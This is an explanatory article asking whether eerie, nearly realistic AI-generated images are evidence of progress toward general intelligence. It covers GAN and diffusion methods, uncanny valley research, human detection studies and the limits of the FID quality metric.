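# Uncanny generated images as evidence about progress toward general intelligence

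## What does it mean to read a generated image as a sign of general intelligence?

Generative models are programs that produce new images, video or text resembling their training examples. Some of their pictures look almost real but slightly wrong, and many people who see them feel that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do, must be close. Well-informed people looking at the same picture have disagreed about whether that feeling is evidence about AGI.

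The picture dates from April 2022, when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a program that turns written descriptions into images. Its images of an astronaut riding a horse illustrated Axios' *This new AI can create realistic images from your text commands* (2022). Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Axios that neural networks needed to "master the visual world" to gain a more human-like understanding of it. In a headline, *MIT Technology Review* called the astronaut a milestone in AI's journey to make sense of the world. Prafulla Dhariwal, one of DALL-E 2's developers, told the magazine that models connecting vision and language were a crucial step toward AGI. In the same article, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, said that this kind of improvement brings AGI no closer.

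A few weeks later, in *Horse rides astronaut*, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that it was wrong to conclude that AGI is imminent because image generators keep improving, though he admitted the conclusion was tempting. He also thought OpenAI wanted people to draw it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted 45 minutes after the announcement that AGI was going to be "wild".

Dhariwal and Etzioni could have agreed about every detail of the astronaut image and still disagreed about AGI, because they differed over how a picture relates to the program that made it and how that program relates to intelligence in general.

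### How the programs make pictures

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced what is now known as a GAN, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image, either a real one from the training set or one made by the generator, and outputs a probability that it is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to better distinguish real from generated images and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator is more likely to judge its images real. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

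They also worked out where the contest ends. Write r(x) for the probability of an image x among real images, and g(x) for its probability among the generator's. The best possible discriminator then outputs

D(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + g(x)).

If the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, the best possible discriminator gives every image a ½ probability of being real, which is no better than chance. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. Real GANs fall short of exact reproduction, for instance by turning many different random inputs into the same picture. The training score depends only on how well the generator's images pass as real. The generator may acquire something like knowledge of what a horse is because that helps it produce convincing images, but training doesn't reward the knowledge itself.

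Diffusion models, the family to which DALL-E 2 belongs, work differently. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, took real images and added random noise in 1,000 small steps, until no trace of the original remained. Because the noise follows a known schedule, they could jump straight to any step:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise,

where a falls from nearly 1 at the start to nearly 0 at the end. The network receives the noisy image and the number of the step, and has to output the noise. Training shrinks the squared difference between its output and the noise that actually went in. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts a little of what the network identifies as noise, mixes in a smaller dose of fresh randomness, and repeats this 1,000 times. The New York Times' *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting*, a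 column from 2022, gave general readers the short version: random pixels, which the program refines over and over until they match a text description.

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes DALL-E 2, which turns captions into pictures using an existing network called CLIP. CLIP represents captions and images as lists of numbers in one shared space, so that a caption lies near the pictures it fits. A component called the prior converts the caption into the numbers that a fitting picture might have. A diffusion model called the decoder uses those numbers to draw a picture 64 pixels on each side, and two more diffusion models enlarge it to 256 pixels and then to 1,024. Ramesh and colleagues found that giving the caption to the enlarging models did not help, so the fine detail that makes the astronaut look like a photograph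 comes from networks that never receive the words "astronaut" and "horse".

Image generation methods have changed since then. In *Image Generation Models*, Shirvani (2026) traces the field from GANs through diffusion to flow matching. Like diffusion, flow matching starts with noise, but it needs fewer steps to produce a good image.

### What people mean by general intelligence

In ordinary use, AGI means the ability to do most intellectual tasks that people can do, including new ones. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort rival definitions by whether a system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines it as a system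 that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Goldfeder and colleagues would rather drop the term because they think humans are specialists too.

The astronaut picture is direct but modest evidence of progress toward general intelligence under OpenAI's definition, because people earn a living from illustration. It is almost none by itself under Chollet's, because we can't tell from a finished picture how many examples the model needed before it could draw one.

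In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten areas of cognition at ten points each, and generating images and short videos accounts for three of the ten points for visual processing. A flawless image generator that could do nothing else would therefore score 3 out of 100. GPT-5, a leading OpenAI model of 2025, got two of those three points and 57 overall, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Models have improved a great deal since, so these scores are out of date. The three-point weight does not depend on any model's performance, but it does assume that all ten areas are equally important, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

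*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition leaves open whether performance in response to a prompt is enough. This matters quite a lot for pictures, because DALL-E 2 drew the astronaut on a horse only after somebody thought of the idea and typed it in.

The term "AGI" has meanwhile become looser as more people use it. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes a term from technical papers whose meaning has slipped. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports objections from experts. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition,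 a test or a threshold. The first measurement in the society's own comparison is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a program explores unfamiliar environments and has to infer the goal without instructions. It doesn't involve making pictures. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. If people can still argue about whether AGI is here after a result like that, a reaction to a picture is unlikely to settle the question.

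### Eeriness, awe and the sense of a mind

People who say a generated image gives them a strange feeling may be reporting any of three reactions. One is eeriness. A detail such as a hand or a gaze is slightly wrong, and the viewer recoils, as the uncanny valley hypothesis predicts for near-human likenesses. Another is awe at something the program got right, such as the light on an astronaut's suit. The third is the sense that a mind behind the picture understood the request and imagined the scene.

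Reports tend not to distinguish between these, as in the headline of Creative Bloq's *AI art generator provokes horror and awe online*. The article describes earlier image generators as having an "uncanny valley quality" and DALL-E 2 as the one that sent the internet wild, which sounds as if awe replaced eeriness. But the subheading is about what the program means for artists, so some of the horror was presumably about artists' jobs rather than the pictures.

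Eeriness is a reaction to a defect in an image and awe is a reaction to its success, so a better model should cause less eeriness and more awe, at least until people get used to it. Someone who takes both feelings as signs that AGI is near will count every picture as evidence unless it is plainly bad. One can coherently read eeriness as a sign of progress, on the grounds that only a program that has come close to realism can narrowly miss it. But on that reading, the disappearance of eeriness must count as further progress, and the feeling marks a stage that models pass through on the way to realism.

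Unlike the other two, the sense of a mind already includes a belief about the model, and it can easily arise when that belief is false. Marcus recalls Clever Hans, a horse that answered arithmetic problems by stamping its hoof. The horse was watching its master for unintended cues about when to stop, but the audience saw correct answers and inferred that it was calculating.

In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that there is no fire alarm for AGI. A commenter suggested that home robots that can speak might serve as one, because they would set off the uncanny valley reaction and people would start to feel the danger. This prediction is about public attitudes, and it could come true even if the feeling had no relation to how capable or dangerous the robots were.

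### From the feeling to the forecast

To get from a feeling about a picture to a belief about AGI, a viewer has to make three inferences:

1. The feeling reflects a property of the image.
2. That property reflects an ability of the model.
3. That ability reflects progress toward general intelligence.

Any one of these can fail while the other two hold.

A viewer's uncanny feeling may have little to do with the image. The viewer may be reacting to having just read that AGI is going to be wild, or simply to knowing that a machine made the picture. If the same person would feel nothing on seeing the picture unlabeled in a magazine, the image itself did not cause the feeling.

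Judging a model by one of its images is more error-prone than one might expect. Somebody usually chose the image, and Ramesh and colleagues label the striking ones at the front of their paper as selected samples. A real property of an image can also come from a simpler ability than the one it suggests. Google's Imagen, which followed DALL-E 2 by a few weeks, drew an excellent astronaut on a horse, but Marcus reports that four attempts at a horse riding an astronaut all failed. Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, then got the right picture by wording the prompt differently. Marcus concluded that Imagen could draw the scene and that its weakness lay in connecting words to pictures, which made him doubt that it had understood the easier prompt either. He acknowledges that he had no access to Imagen and worked from other people's examples, and the failure belongs to the models of 2022. Still,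 Ramesh and colleagues had found a similar problem in their own system. When asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube, it tended to mix up the colors, and they suspected that CLIP's numbers do not record which color goes with which object.

Even a model that is better in the statistical sense can make worse pictures. Ho and colleagues trained their diffusion model on a set of small photographs, once with a strict objective and once with a simplified one. The strict objective gave a slightly better fit to the data, at 3.70 bits per dimension against 3.75 (lower is better), but far worse images. Its score on FID, a standard measure of distance from real photographs, was 13.51, compared with 3.17 for the simplified objective. This is partly because most of the information in such a fit describes detail too fine for anyone to see.

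Etzioni and Dhariwal disagreed about the inference from the model to general intelligence. Dhariwal treated combining vision and language as a component of general intelligence, so that progress on the first is progress on the second. The inference could also rest on a shared cause. Shirvani attributes the advance of image generation mainly to better algorithms, more data and more computing power, and if these also drive AI as a whole, better pictures could be a symptom of general progress without being part of it. If neither connection holds, a model could draw perfectly without bringing AGI any closer, as Etzioni's remark implies.

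Asking how far each inference holds requires a definition of evidence. Let H be a hypothesis, for example that AGI will arrive within ten years, and let E be an observation, for example that a viewer finds a generated portrait eerie. The likelihood ratio is the probability of E if H is true, divided by the probability of E if H is false. E is evidence for H when the ratio is above 1 and evidence against it when the ratio is below 1. At exactly 1 it is no evidence at all. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the effect on belief:

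P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H).

The odds after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The strength of the viewer's feeling is not part of this formula. A viewer can be shaken by a portrait and learn nothing about how close AGI is, if people would be just as shaken in a world where only image generation had advanced quickly and AGI was a century off.

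The discriminator in a GAN estimates the same likelihood ratio. Its ideal output D(x), converted to odds, equals r(x)/g(x), the likelihood of the image if it is real divided by its likelihood if the generator made it. Training the generator pushes this ratio toward 1, where the image gives no evidence about whether it is real or generated.

The ratio also limits how strong the evidence from the chain of three inferences can be. If the feeling is evidence about AGI only because it is evidence about the model's abilities, it cannot be stronger evidence than the most informative fact about those abilities would be. Each unreliable step from feeling to image to model brings the feeling's ratio closer to 1. A viewer who could measure the abilities directly would learn nothing more about AGI from the feeling.

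## Why do generated images feel uncanny?

Researchers have studied the eeriness that people report in generated images, but mostly in robots and animated faces. Masahiro Mori, a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, introduced the idea in a short essay in an obscure Japanese journal in 1970, calling the phenomenon *bukimi no tani*. The English name "uncanny valley" first appeared in a 1978 book, according to *An Uncanny Mind* (Kageki, 2012).

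### Mori's curve

*The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), the authorized translation of Mori's essay, plots people's affinity for a thing against how human it looks. An industrial robot is near the origin because it looks nothing like a person and people feel little for it. A toy robot with a face and limbs is halfway up the curve's first peak. Affinity keeps rising with likeness, drops sharply below zero just short of full likeness, then climbs to its highest point at a healthy human being.

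Mori's main example is a prosthetic hand with wrinkles, veins and fingerprints. It looks real at a glance, but someone who shakes it finds it limp and cold, and feels a chill on realizing that it is artificial. The hand still looks the same, and only the person's belief about it has changed, as can happen when a viewer learns that a machine made a picture.

He also thought that movement makes the hills higher and the valley deeper. A robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka smiled using 29 pairs of artificial muscles, and its smile looked creepy at half speed. If he was right, a flawed generated video should disturb people more than a still image with similar flaws.

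Mori had no measurements for his graph. Mara, Appel and Gnambs, in *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, describe it as based on his personal experience and conjecture. *No Place for Robots*, a critical rereading of the Japanese essay, objects that people still treat it almost as a law of nature.

### Is there really a valley?

*A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) pooled 247 measured effects from 72 studies. It expressed each as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. The pooled value was 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.22. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is large.

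That figure is probably too high. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which often happens when small studies that find no effect stay unpublished. After Diel and colleagues dropped the 66 least precise effects, g fell to 0.68. They also had to leave out 26 of 98 eligible studies because the published reports lacked the information needed to calculate an effect size, mostly for results that were not statistically significant. But 0.68 is still a substantial effect, and the distribution of p-values gave no sign that researchers had adjusted their analyses to get significant results.

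A large average effect does not establish Mori's curve, though, because the valley has two sides. Comparing near-human things with real people gave a g of 1.34, but nearly any theory predicts that people prefer people to androids. Mori's more distinctive prediction is that near-human things will also be rated worse than plainly artificial ones. That comparison gave a g of 0.64, and the result depended on the question. The effect was clearer when people rated how "eerie" or "creepy" something was than when they rated how "likable" it was, presumably because an android can be creepy and still seem friendlier than a machine with no face.

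Some experiments have found other shapes. Diel and colleagues cite one in which affinity rose steadily with human likeness, an "uncanny slope", and two in which people responded no differently to androids and humans. Mara and colleagues pooled 49 studies with 3,556 participants who had rated actual robots on a standard questionnaire. Liking rose with human likeness and then leveled off, without the predicted drop. But hardly any of the robots scored above 3.5 out of 5 for human likeness, so there was little data in the range where Mori placed the valley, and Mara and colleagues conclude that they can neither confirm nor reject it. Movement did not strengthen the relationship, which counts against Mori's second idea, although only 19 of the 131 robot evaluations involved a robot that stayed still.

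Studies of animated characters cover more of the range of realism. *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience* (2025), which combines many comparisons of avatars, reports more eeriness at medium realism than at low or high realism. *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks* (2025) reports U-shaped ratings of liking, friendliness and ease across robots, androids and humans. This is decent evidence that nearly human likenesses are often eerier than both cruder and better ones, but nobody has mapped the curve well enough to infer a level of realism from it.

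### Four explanations

One explanation is that a face disturbs people when its parts differ in realism, such as photographic skin around glassy doll's eyes. If so, a uniformly artificial face should not disturb people, and making only its skin more realistic could make it more disturbing. Researchers test this mismatch explanation by transplanting features from one face to another, or by giving a robot a human voice. When Diel and colleagues pooled such experiments, neither method produced a reliable effect.

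A second explanation is uncertainty about category. People dislike being unable to decide whether something is human, so eeriness should peak where the decision is hardest. Researchers usually test this by morphing one image into another in small steps and asking for ratings at each step. Morphing does produce a large effect (g = 0.94), and people take longer to classify the stimuli that are supposed to be uncanny. But morphs between a human face and an avatar of the same shape tend to show no valley, even though they also pass through a point of maximum doubt. Diel and colleagues suspect that other morphs produce the effect because blending a person with a robot or an animal distorts the proportions of the face.

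A 2016 experiment by MacDorman and Chattopadhyay, cited in Ramaswamy and Chockler's *Harnessing Quantitative Creativity to Explore the Uncanny Valley of Synthetic Faces*, compared these two explanations. Making a face less consistent in its realism increased the uncanny effect, while making its category less certain did not. This supports the mismatch explanation more than the pooled result does, and it is hard to say whether the experiment or the pooled result deserves more weight.

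A broader explanation is violated prediction. People expect something that looks human to have human proportions, movement and warmth, and find it eerie when it doesn't. Mori's cold handshake fits this well. If so, a given flaw should matter more as everything around it becomes more realistic, because realism sharpens the expectation. Experiments with distorted faces support this. Distorting a face produced the largest effect of any method in the meta-analysis (g = 1.46). Diel and colleagues also describe studies in which people tolerated odd proportions less and found exaggerated expressions stranger as the faces became more realistic.

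The prediction can also apply to animals. Across four studies that used them, the pooled effect was 1.94. Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, tested the predictions of nine theories and found support for configural processing, in which people perceive a familiar thing through the arrangement of its parts and are sensitive to small errors in that arrangement.

The remaining explanation is disease avoidance. On this account, which *Understanding the influence of AI labels on consumer psychology* (2026) summarizes, people read anomalies in a near-human body as signs of infection and recoil by instinct. Mori similarly connected the valley with corpses and self-preservation, though he admitted that he had not thought about it deeply. If this explanation is right, the feeling should resemble disgust, and to some extent it does. Disgust and fear predict ratings of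 "eerie" and "creepy" better than anxiety does. Macaques also show an uncanny valley effect, as one would expect of an evolved defense. But among the types of measure that gave a reliable effect in the meta-analysis, disgust gave the weakest, and disease avoidance does not obviously explain why an image of a house would feel uncanny.

### Bats, golf clubs and stop signs

Nearly all of these experiments used likenesses of people or animals, but an image generator can make mistakes in drawing any subject. In 2021, members of an online forum looked at sample images from the first DALL-E, the predecessor of the program that drew the astronaut. One of them felt disgusted and slightly nauseated, and wondered if this was the uncanny valley. Another felt no such disgust and found the pictures attractive on the whole.

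The complaints were specific. A golfer noticed a club with a shaft coming out of both sides of the head. A former San Francisco resident recognized the view from an old apartment, but a shop was missing and a street sloped the wrong way. Plates of food looked like the plastic displays outside a restaurant. A picture of "a stack of bats" showed the animals when the viewer expected sports equipment. One person who thought they were used to such distortions was still surprised by a red octagonal stop sign.

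Violated prediction explains most of these reactions. The golfer was disturbed by golf clubs because he or she had seen thousands of them, and a stop sign is about as standardized as an object can be. Disease avoidance explains the food well and perhaps the bats, as one commenter suggested, but not the golf clubs. *Psychological mechanisms linking AI hallucinations to user trust and behavioral intentions* (2026) applies the effect similarly broadly, to any image that is highly realistic without being fully natural, including generated video. These few self-selected anecdotes can't decide between theories, but they do suggest that the feeling depends on what the viewer knows, because someone who has never played golf would feel fine looking at the same picture.

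Another commenter had felt this way since DeepDream, an earlier Google program that filled photographs with hallucinatory patterns. The feeling faded with exposure, then came back somewhat weaker with each new type of generated image. This is one person's recollection. The feeling may have weakened because the commenter was getting used to generated images in general, or because each new type contained fewer errors than the last.

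### Can people tell generated images from real ones?

Most recent experiments ask viewers to judge whether an image is real or generated, which is easier to score than eeriness. In the best-known early experiment, from 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid showed 315 people 128 faces each, half photographs and half made by a GAN. Average accuracy was 48.2%, slightly worse than guessing. *What you see is not what you get anymore* reports that a separate group of 219 people trained to spot typical flaws averaged 59%. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's *This Month in Generative AI* (2024), Farid says that such faces have "passed through the uncanny valley", meaning that people can no longer distinguish them from real ones.

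Likeness and affinity need separate measurements. People have rated GAN faces as more trustworthy than real ones, which suggests that those faces had passed the uncanny valley. The ratings also count against category uncertainty as the explanation for eeriness. If that explanation were right, the eeriest faces would be those that people cannot classify as real or generated.

Some generated faces look more real than real ones. Miller and colleagues named this AI hyperrealism. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* reports their explanation that generated faces seem more average, more familiar and less memorable than real faces, and that people mistake these qualities for authenticity. The effect may be specific to GANs. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026) used faces from diffusion models and did not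 find it. Participants judged real faces to be real more often than they did generated faces, and they rated the generated faces as slightly more distinctive. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (2026), people identified AI faces at better than chance, remembered them better than real faces and found them more attractive.

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, which collected 749,828 judgments from 50,444 people on a public website during 2024. In the main phase, visitors judged 149 photographs and 450 images from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Their average accuracy was 76% on the generated images and 74% on the photographs. These averages leave out images that more than 90% of people got right, so accuracy on the whole set was higher.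 The researchers had picked the 450 generated images from more than 3,000 candidates for their realism. When they later generated new images from some of the same prompts and kept all of them, the hand-picked versions were harder to detect than 84% of the new ones.

Kamali and colleagues also varied how long an image stayed on the screen. Accuracy on generated images was 72% after one second and 82% after twenty, so much of the evidence is visible at a glance, but not all of it. When asked how they could tell an image was generated, people mostly mentioned bodies and faces. When the researchers inspected the harder images themselves, they found more errors in objects, such as a backpack strap that merged into a jacket. Viewers seem most alert to the errors that the uncanny valley literature is about, and seem to overlook others that are just as common.

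Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, ran an online quiz for Microsoft with a wider range of subjects. More than 12,500 players made about 287,000 judgments in one week of August 2024 and got 62% right, doing best with people and worst with landscapes. Only three of the thousand or so images fooled more than 80% of players, and all three were real photographs, so an image can evidently look artificial even when no generative model was involved. The hardest, with only 12.6% of answers correct, shows American troops in Afghanistan beneath a helicopter whose rotor blades seem frozen.

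More recent results conflict. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) tested 165 people on a set of 120 deliberately difficult images, with the fakes made in Midjourney, and measured 54% accuracy. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) measured an average accuracy of 85.2% among 1,664 adults, who each saw 20 portraits drawn from 70 photographs and 140 counterparts made with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 in July 2025.

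These numbers are not a valid time series, because generated faces did not become much less realistic between 2022 and 2025. A follow-up paper, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), offers two reasons for the high score. The task was narrow and clean, and people may be learning the telltale signs of generated images, although the data cannot be used to test this. Accuracy also depended heavily on the viewer. For the same pool of pictures, it was about 88% among people in their twenties and 66% among people in their sixties. The best of 19 AI models tested on those pictures, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 92.8%, so the pictures contained clues that many of the human viewers missed.

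Kim and Kim also come closest to measuring how much a feeling helps people recognize generated images. They asked participants how they had made their decisions, and "feeling/intuition" was among the most popular answers. Among people using phones, those who relied on it scored 1.9 percentage points higher, after adjusting for age, sex and other strategies. Those who paid attention to texture scored 4 points higher. Among people using computers, no strategy made a reliable difference. Intuition is a wider category than eeriness, and people are not always good at reporting how they decide. Still, this suggests that gut feeling carries a little information about whether an image is generated.

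A viewer's brain activity may reveal more about whether an image is generated than the viewer's guess does. Ramaswamy and Chockler cite a 2022 study in which generated faces and photographs produced different brain activity, even though the viewers guessed at close to chance and could not say what was wrong.

### One feeling, two levels of realism

Suppose that an image feels eerie because it departs from what the viewer expects, and that viewers notice departures more as images become more realistic. A deliberately simple model captures both tendencies. Let R be realism, from 0 for an unrecognizable smear to 1 for a perfect likeness. Let the remaining error be 1 − R, and let sensitivity to error equal R. Then

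eeriness = R × (1 − R).

The numbers below are an illustration and do not come from an experiment.

| Realism R | Example | Eeriness | Can viewers tell it is generated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A smear of color | 0 | Yes |
| 0.2 | A crude, cartoonish face | 0.16 | Yes |
| 0.5 | A convincing head with badly misplaced eyes | 0.25 | Yes |
| 0.8 | A photographic portrait with one odd detail | 0.16 | Often |
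| 1 | A portrait that passes for a photograph | 0 | No |

An eeriness of 0.16 fits both a crude face and a nearly perfect one, and zero fits both a smear and a flawless portrait. In Mori's version the worst point lies much closer to full likeness, but any curve that rises and then falls back to where it started has the same ambiguity. If someone reports only that a picture was mildly eerie, the likelihood ratio between a generator at a likeness of 0.2 and one at 0.8 is 1.

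Anyone who can see the picture can tell whether a face is a cartoon or close to a photograph, but they can tell from how it looks, and the eeriness adds little. Asking people whether the image is real also separates the two cases, provided that the viewers and the method of choosing images stay the same. Once the images are so realistic that people can only guess, neither their accuracy nor their unease can be used to measure further improvement in the generator.

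Changes in the feeling over time are even harder to interpret. As a generator improves, its images should become eerier at first and then less eerie. The feeling may also fade because the viewer has seen a lot of generated images, as the forum member who remembered DeepDream described. Kim and Kim found that people who reported more exposure to AI were somewhat better at spotting generated portraits. If both patterns hold generally, experienced viewers could feel less uneasy about generated images even as they get better at identifying them.

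## What in the model produces the uncanny look?

A viewer who recoils from a generated hand has often noticed a real error, such as a sixth finger, even though the skin is flawless. Because of how they learn, generative models have for most of their history produced pictures like this, convincing in each small patch but wrong as a whole.

### Texture first, anatomy later

Diffusion training penalizes the squared error in the predicted noise, summed over all pixels, so the penalty for a mistake depends on how many pixels it affects and how badly. Getting the skin wrong affects the whole hand, while a sixth finger might cover 2% of the picture, and most of its pixels would still be plausible skin. Training also measures error only on noisy versions of real photographs, where hands have five fingers. Six-fingered hands appear when the trained model generates its own pictures, and the training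 objective doesn't penalize them.

Squared error also favors predictions that average the possibilities. Suppose a photograph is so noisy that a certain pixel is equally likely to belong to a finger (value 1) or to the background (value 0). Guessing either value gives an average squared error of ½, while guessing 0.5 gives ¼. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the prediction with the lowest loss is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noise, weighted by their probability. For a very noisy photograph of a hand, this average is a blur of many possible hands.

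The blur should disappear as the noise falls and fewer hands remain possible. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) explains why some of the blending survives. The researchers trained a diffusion model on single numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, then drew 100 million new numbers from it. Some fell in the gaps between clusters, where there was no training data. When the researchers replaced the network's output with the exact mathematical answer, the gaps stayed empty. The exact answer jumps between one cluster and the next, but the network had learned a smooth ramp, which left some numbers in between. More training data and greater distance between clusters each made these numbers rarer.

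*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains that a diffusion model that met its training objective exactly could only reproduce its training images, so anything original in its output comes from a failure to meet that objective. The paper analyzes one form of this failure, in which each pixel's update depends only on a small neighborhood around it. The resulting formula moves each patch of the noisy image toward the training patches it most resembles. In the simplest example, the training set is one all-black image and one all-white image. With neighborhoods of three by three pixels, the formula can produce any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority color of its own neighborhood. These patterns are new, although each patch in them is close to something in the training set.

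The formula predicted the outputs of small trained networks image by image. For the best network on each of four sets of small pictures, the median r² was 0.94 to 0.96 (1 would be a perfect match). The formula also predicted the networks' mistakes, which included trousers with three legs and shirts with three arms. In the last stages of generation, these networks use neighborhoods less than about five pixels wide, which are too small to show how many legs the trousers already have.

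Kamb and Ganguli's theory covers networks without attention, the component that lets distant parts of an image influence each other. For a network with attention, the median r² fell to 0.77, and many of its pictures looked as though it had carved a coherent object out of the patchwork. This problem should therefore be less severe in larger systems that use attention. Researchers also disagree about why models rely on small neighborhoods. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* presents evidence that the reliance comes from the statistics of the images. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) suggests that the data and the network's design probably both contribute, and finds that local structure can help a model produce combinations it never saw in training.

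Favero and colleagues explain why diffusion models learn to produce parts before coherent wholes. They trained diffusion models on an artificial language with nested rules, in which each symbol could expand in m different ways. Learning the rules at level ℓ took a number of examples proportional to m^(ℓ+1), so each further level required m times as many. They then trained a model on small photographs. It produced textures first, then vague patches of color, then object-like parts that didn't fit together, and finally coherent scenes. A text model trained in a similar way learned to form words before it learned to form sentences. On this account, anatomy is among the last things to improve, but it does improve with more data and longer training.

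### A quality score that can't count fingers

Researchers have mostly tracked image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To calculate it, they run tens of thousands of generated images, and a reference set of real ones, through Inception, an older network trained to classify photographs. Inception turns each image into 2,048 numbers, called features. FID compares the averages of these features (μ) and their covariances (Σ), which record how the features vary together, for real images (r) and generated ones (g). Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, give the formula:

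FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(Σr Σg)^½).

With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. A lower score is better. The formula compares the center and shape of two clouds of points, one for each collection of images, so it doesn't measure whether any one picture makes sense. An extra finger on one hand in eight may hardly move the cloud, although a slight fault in texture can shift every point in it.

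In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They trained models on 5,050 photographs of hands, each showing exactly five fingers, and used a separate program to count the fingers in the generated hands. They also trained a version that generated a mask, or silhouette, of each hand along with the picture. The table shows results from one of their sampling methods.

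| Model | Denoising steps | FID | Wrong number of fingers | Other failures, such as blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25 | 29.86 | 12.95% | 18.06% |
| Ordinary | 100 | 25.21 | 14.55% | 10.63% |
| With masks | 25 | 37.69 | 11.41% | 2.94% |
| With masks | 100 | 34.68 | 10.51% | 2.29% |

Taking more steps improved the ordinary model's FID but made its finger counts worse. The version with masks produced more accurate finger counts but had a much worse FID. FID still has some value here, because across sampling settings it closely tracked blur and deformity (all correlations were above 0.88), but it didn't track wrong finger counts, the kind of error people tend to remember.

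FID also can no longer show how far the best generators fall short of real photographs. Yang and colleagues report that real photographs held back from the reference set score 1.68. By training directly on FID, they got a generator down to 0.72, which would make its pictures more realistic than photographs, yet they acknowledge that generated images remain clearly distinguishable from real ones. When they averaged over six networks instead of relying on Inception, their best result was 1.89, on a scale where the held-back photographs score 1. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) compares two recent generators, and Drifting-L has a better FID than iMF-XL/2 (1.24 against 1.48) but is worse on every other measure in the comparison.

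Some of the trouble comes from Inception. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) notes that Inception's features come from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and suit human faces poorly. FID has underrated diffusion models' faces compared with human judgment. Replacing Inception may not be enough. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) finds that the score can get worse as samples improve if the reference images are very varied, and that it still depends on the reference set when newer features are used. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) reports that choices about resizing and JPEG compression can, in extreme cases, improve the FID of images that have become worse. Falling FID scores are therefore weak evidence that a generator has learned how bodies or objects fit together.

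### Familiar errors and what reduced them

Testing a fix on cases its designers did not have in mind helps show whether it made the model more general or only repaired a particular flaw.

**Merged animals.** *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, which drew pictures by category. The paper reports that partly trained versions suffered from "class leakage", in which an image of one class had properties of another. Janelle Shane's AI Weirdness post *The creepiest images generated by BigGAN* lists a dog crossed with a tennis ball ("dogball"), "catflowers" and "hendogs". The likely cause is that a single network draws every category and the label only adjusts what it does. BigGAN was better at dogs, which are common in ImageNet and mostly recognizable by texture, than at crowds, which are rarer and have more large-scale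 structure.

Processing eight times as many images per training step raised the Inception Score, another automatic measure of quality, by 46%. Roughly doubling the number of parameters added another 21%. The gain from scale was fairly general, since nobody had to fix the hendogs separately. But Brock and colleagues also made individual images look better without changing the network, by keeping the generator's random inputs close to their average. This "truncation trick" reduced the variety of the images. Somebody who saw only the truncated pictures would have wrongly inferred that the model had improved. Hybrids such as dogballs now rarely appear unless somebody asks for them.

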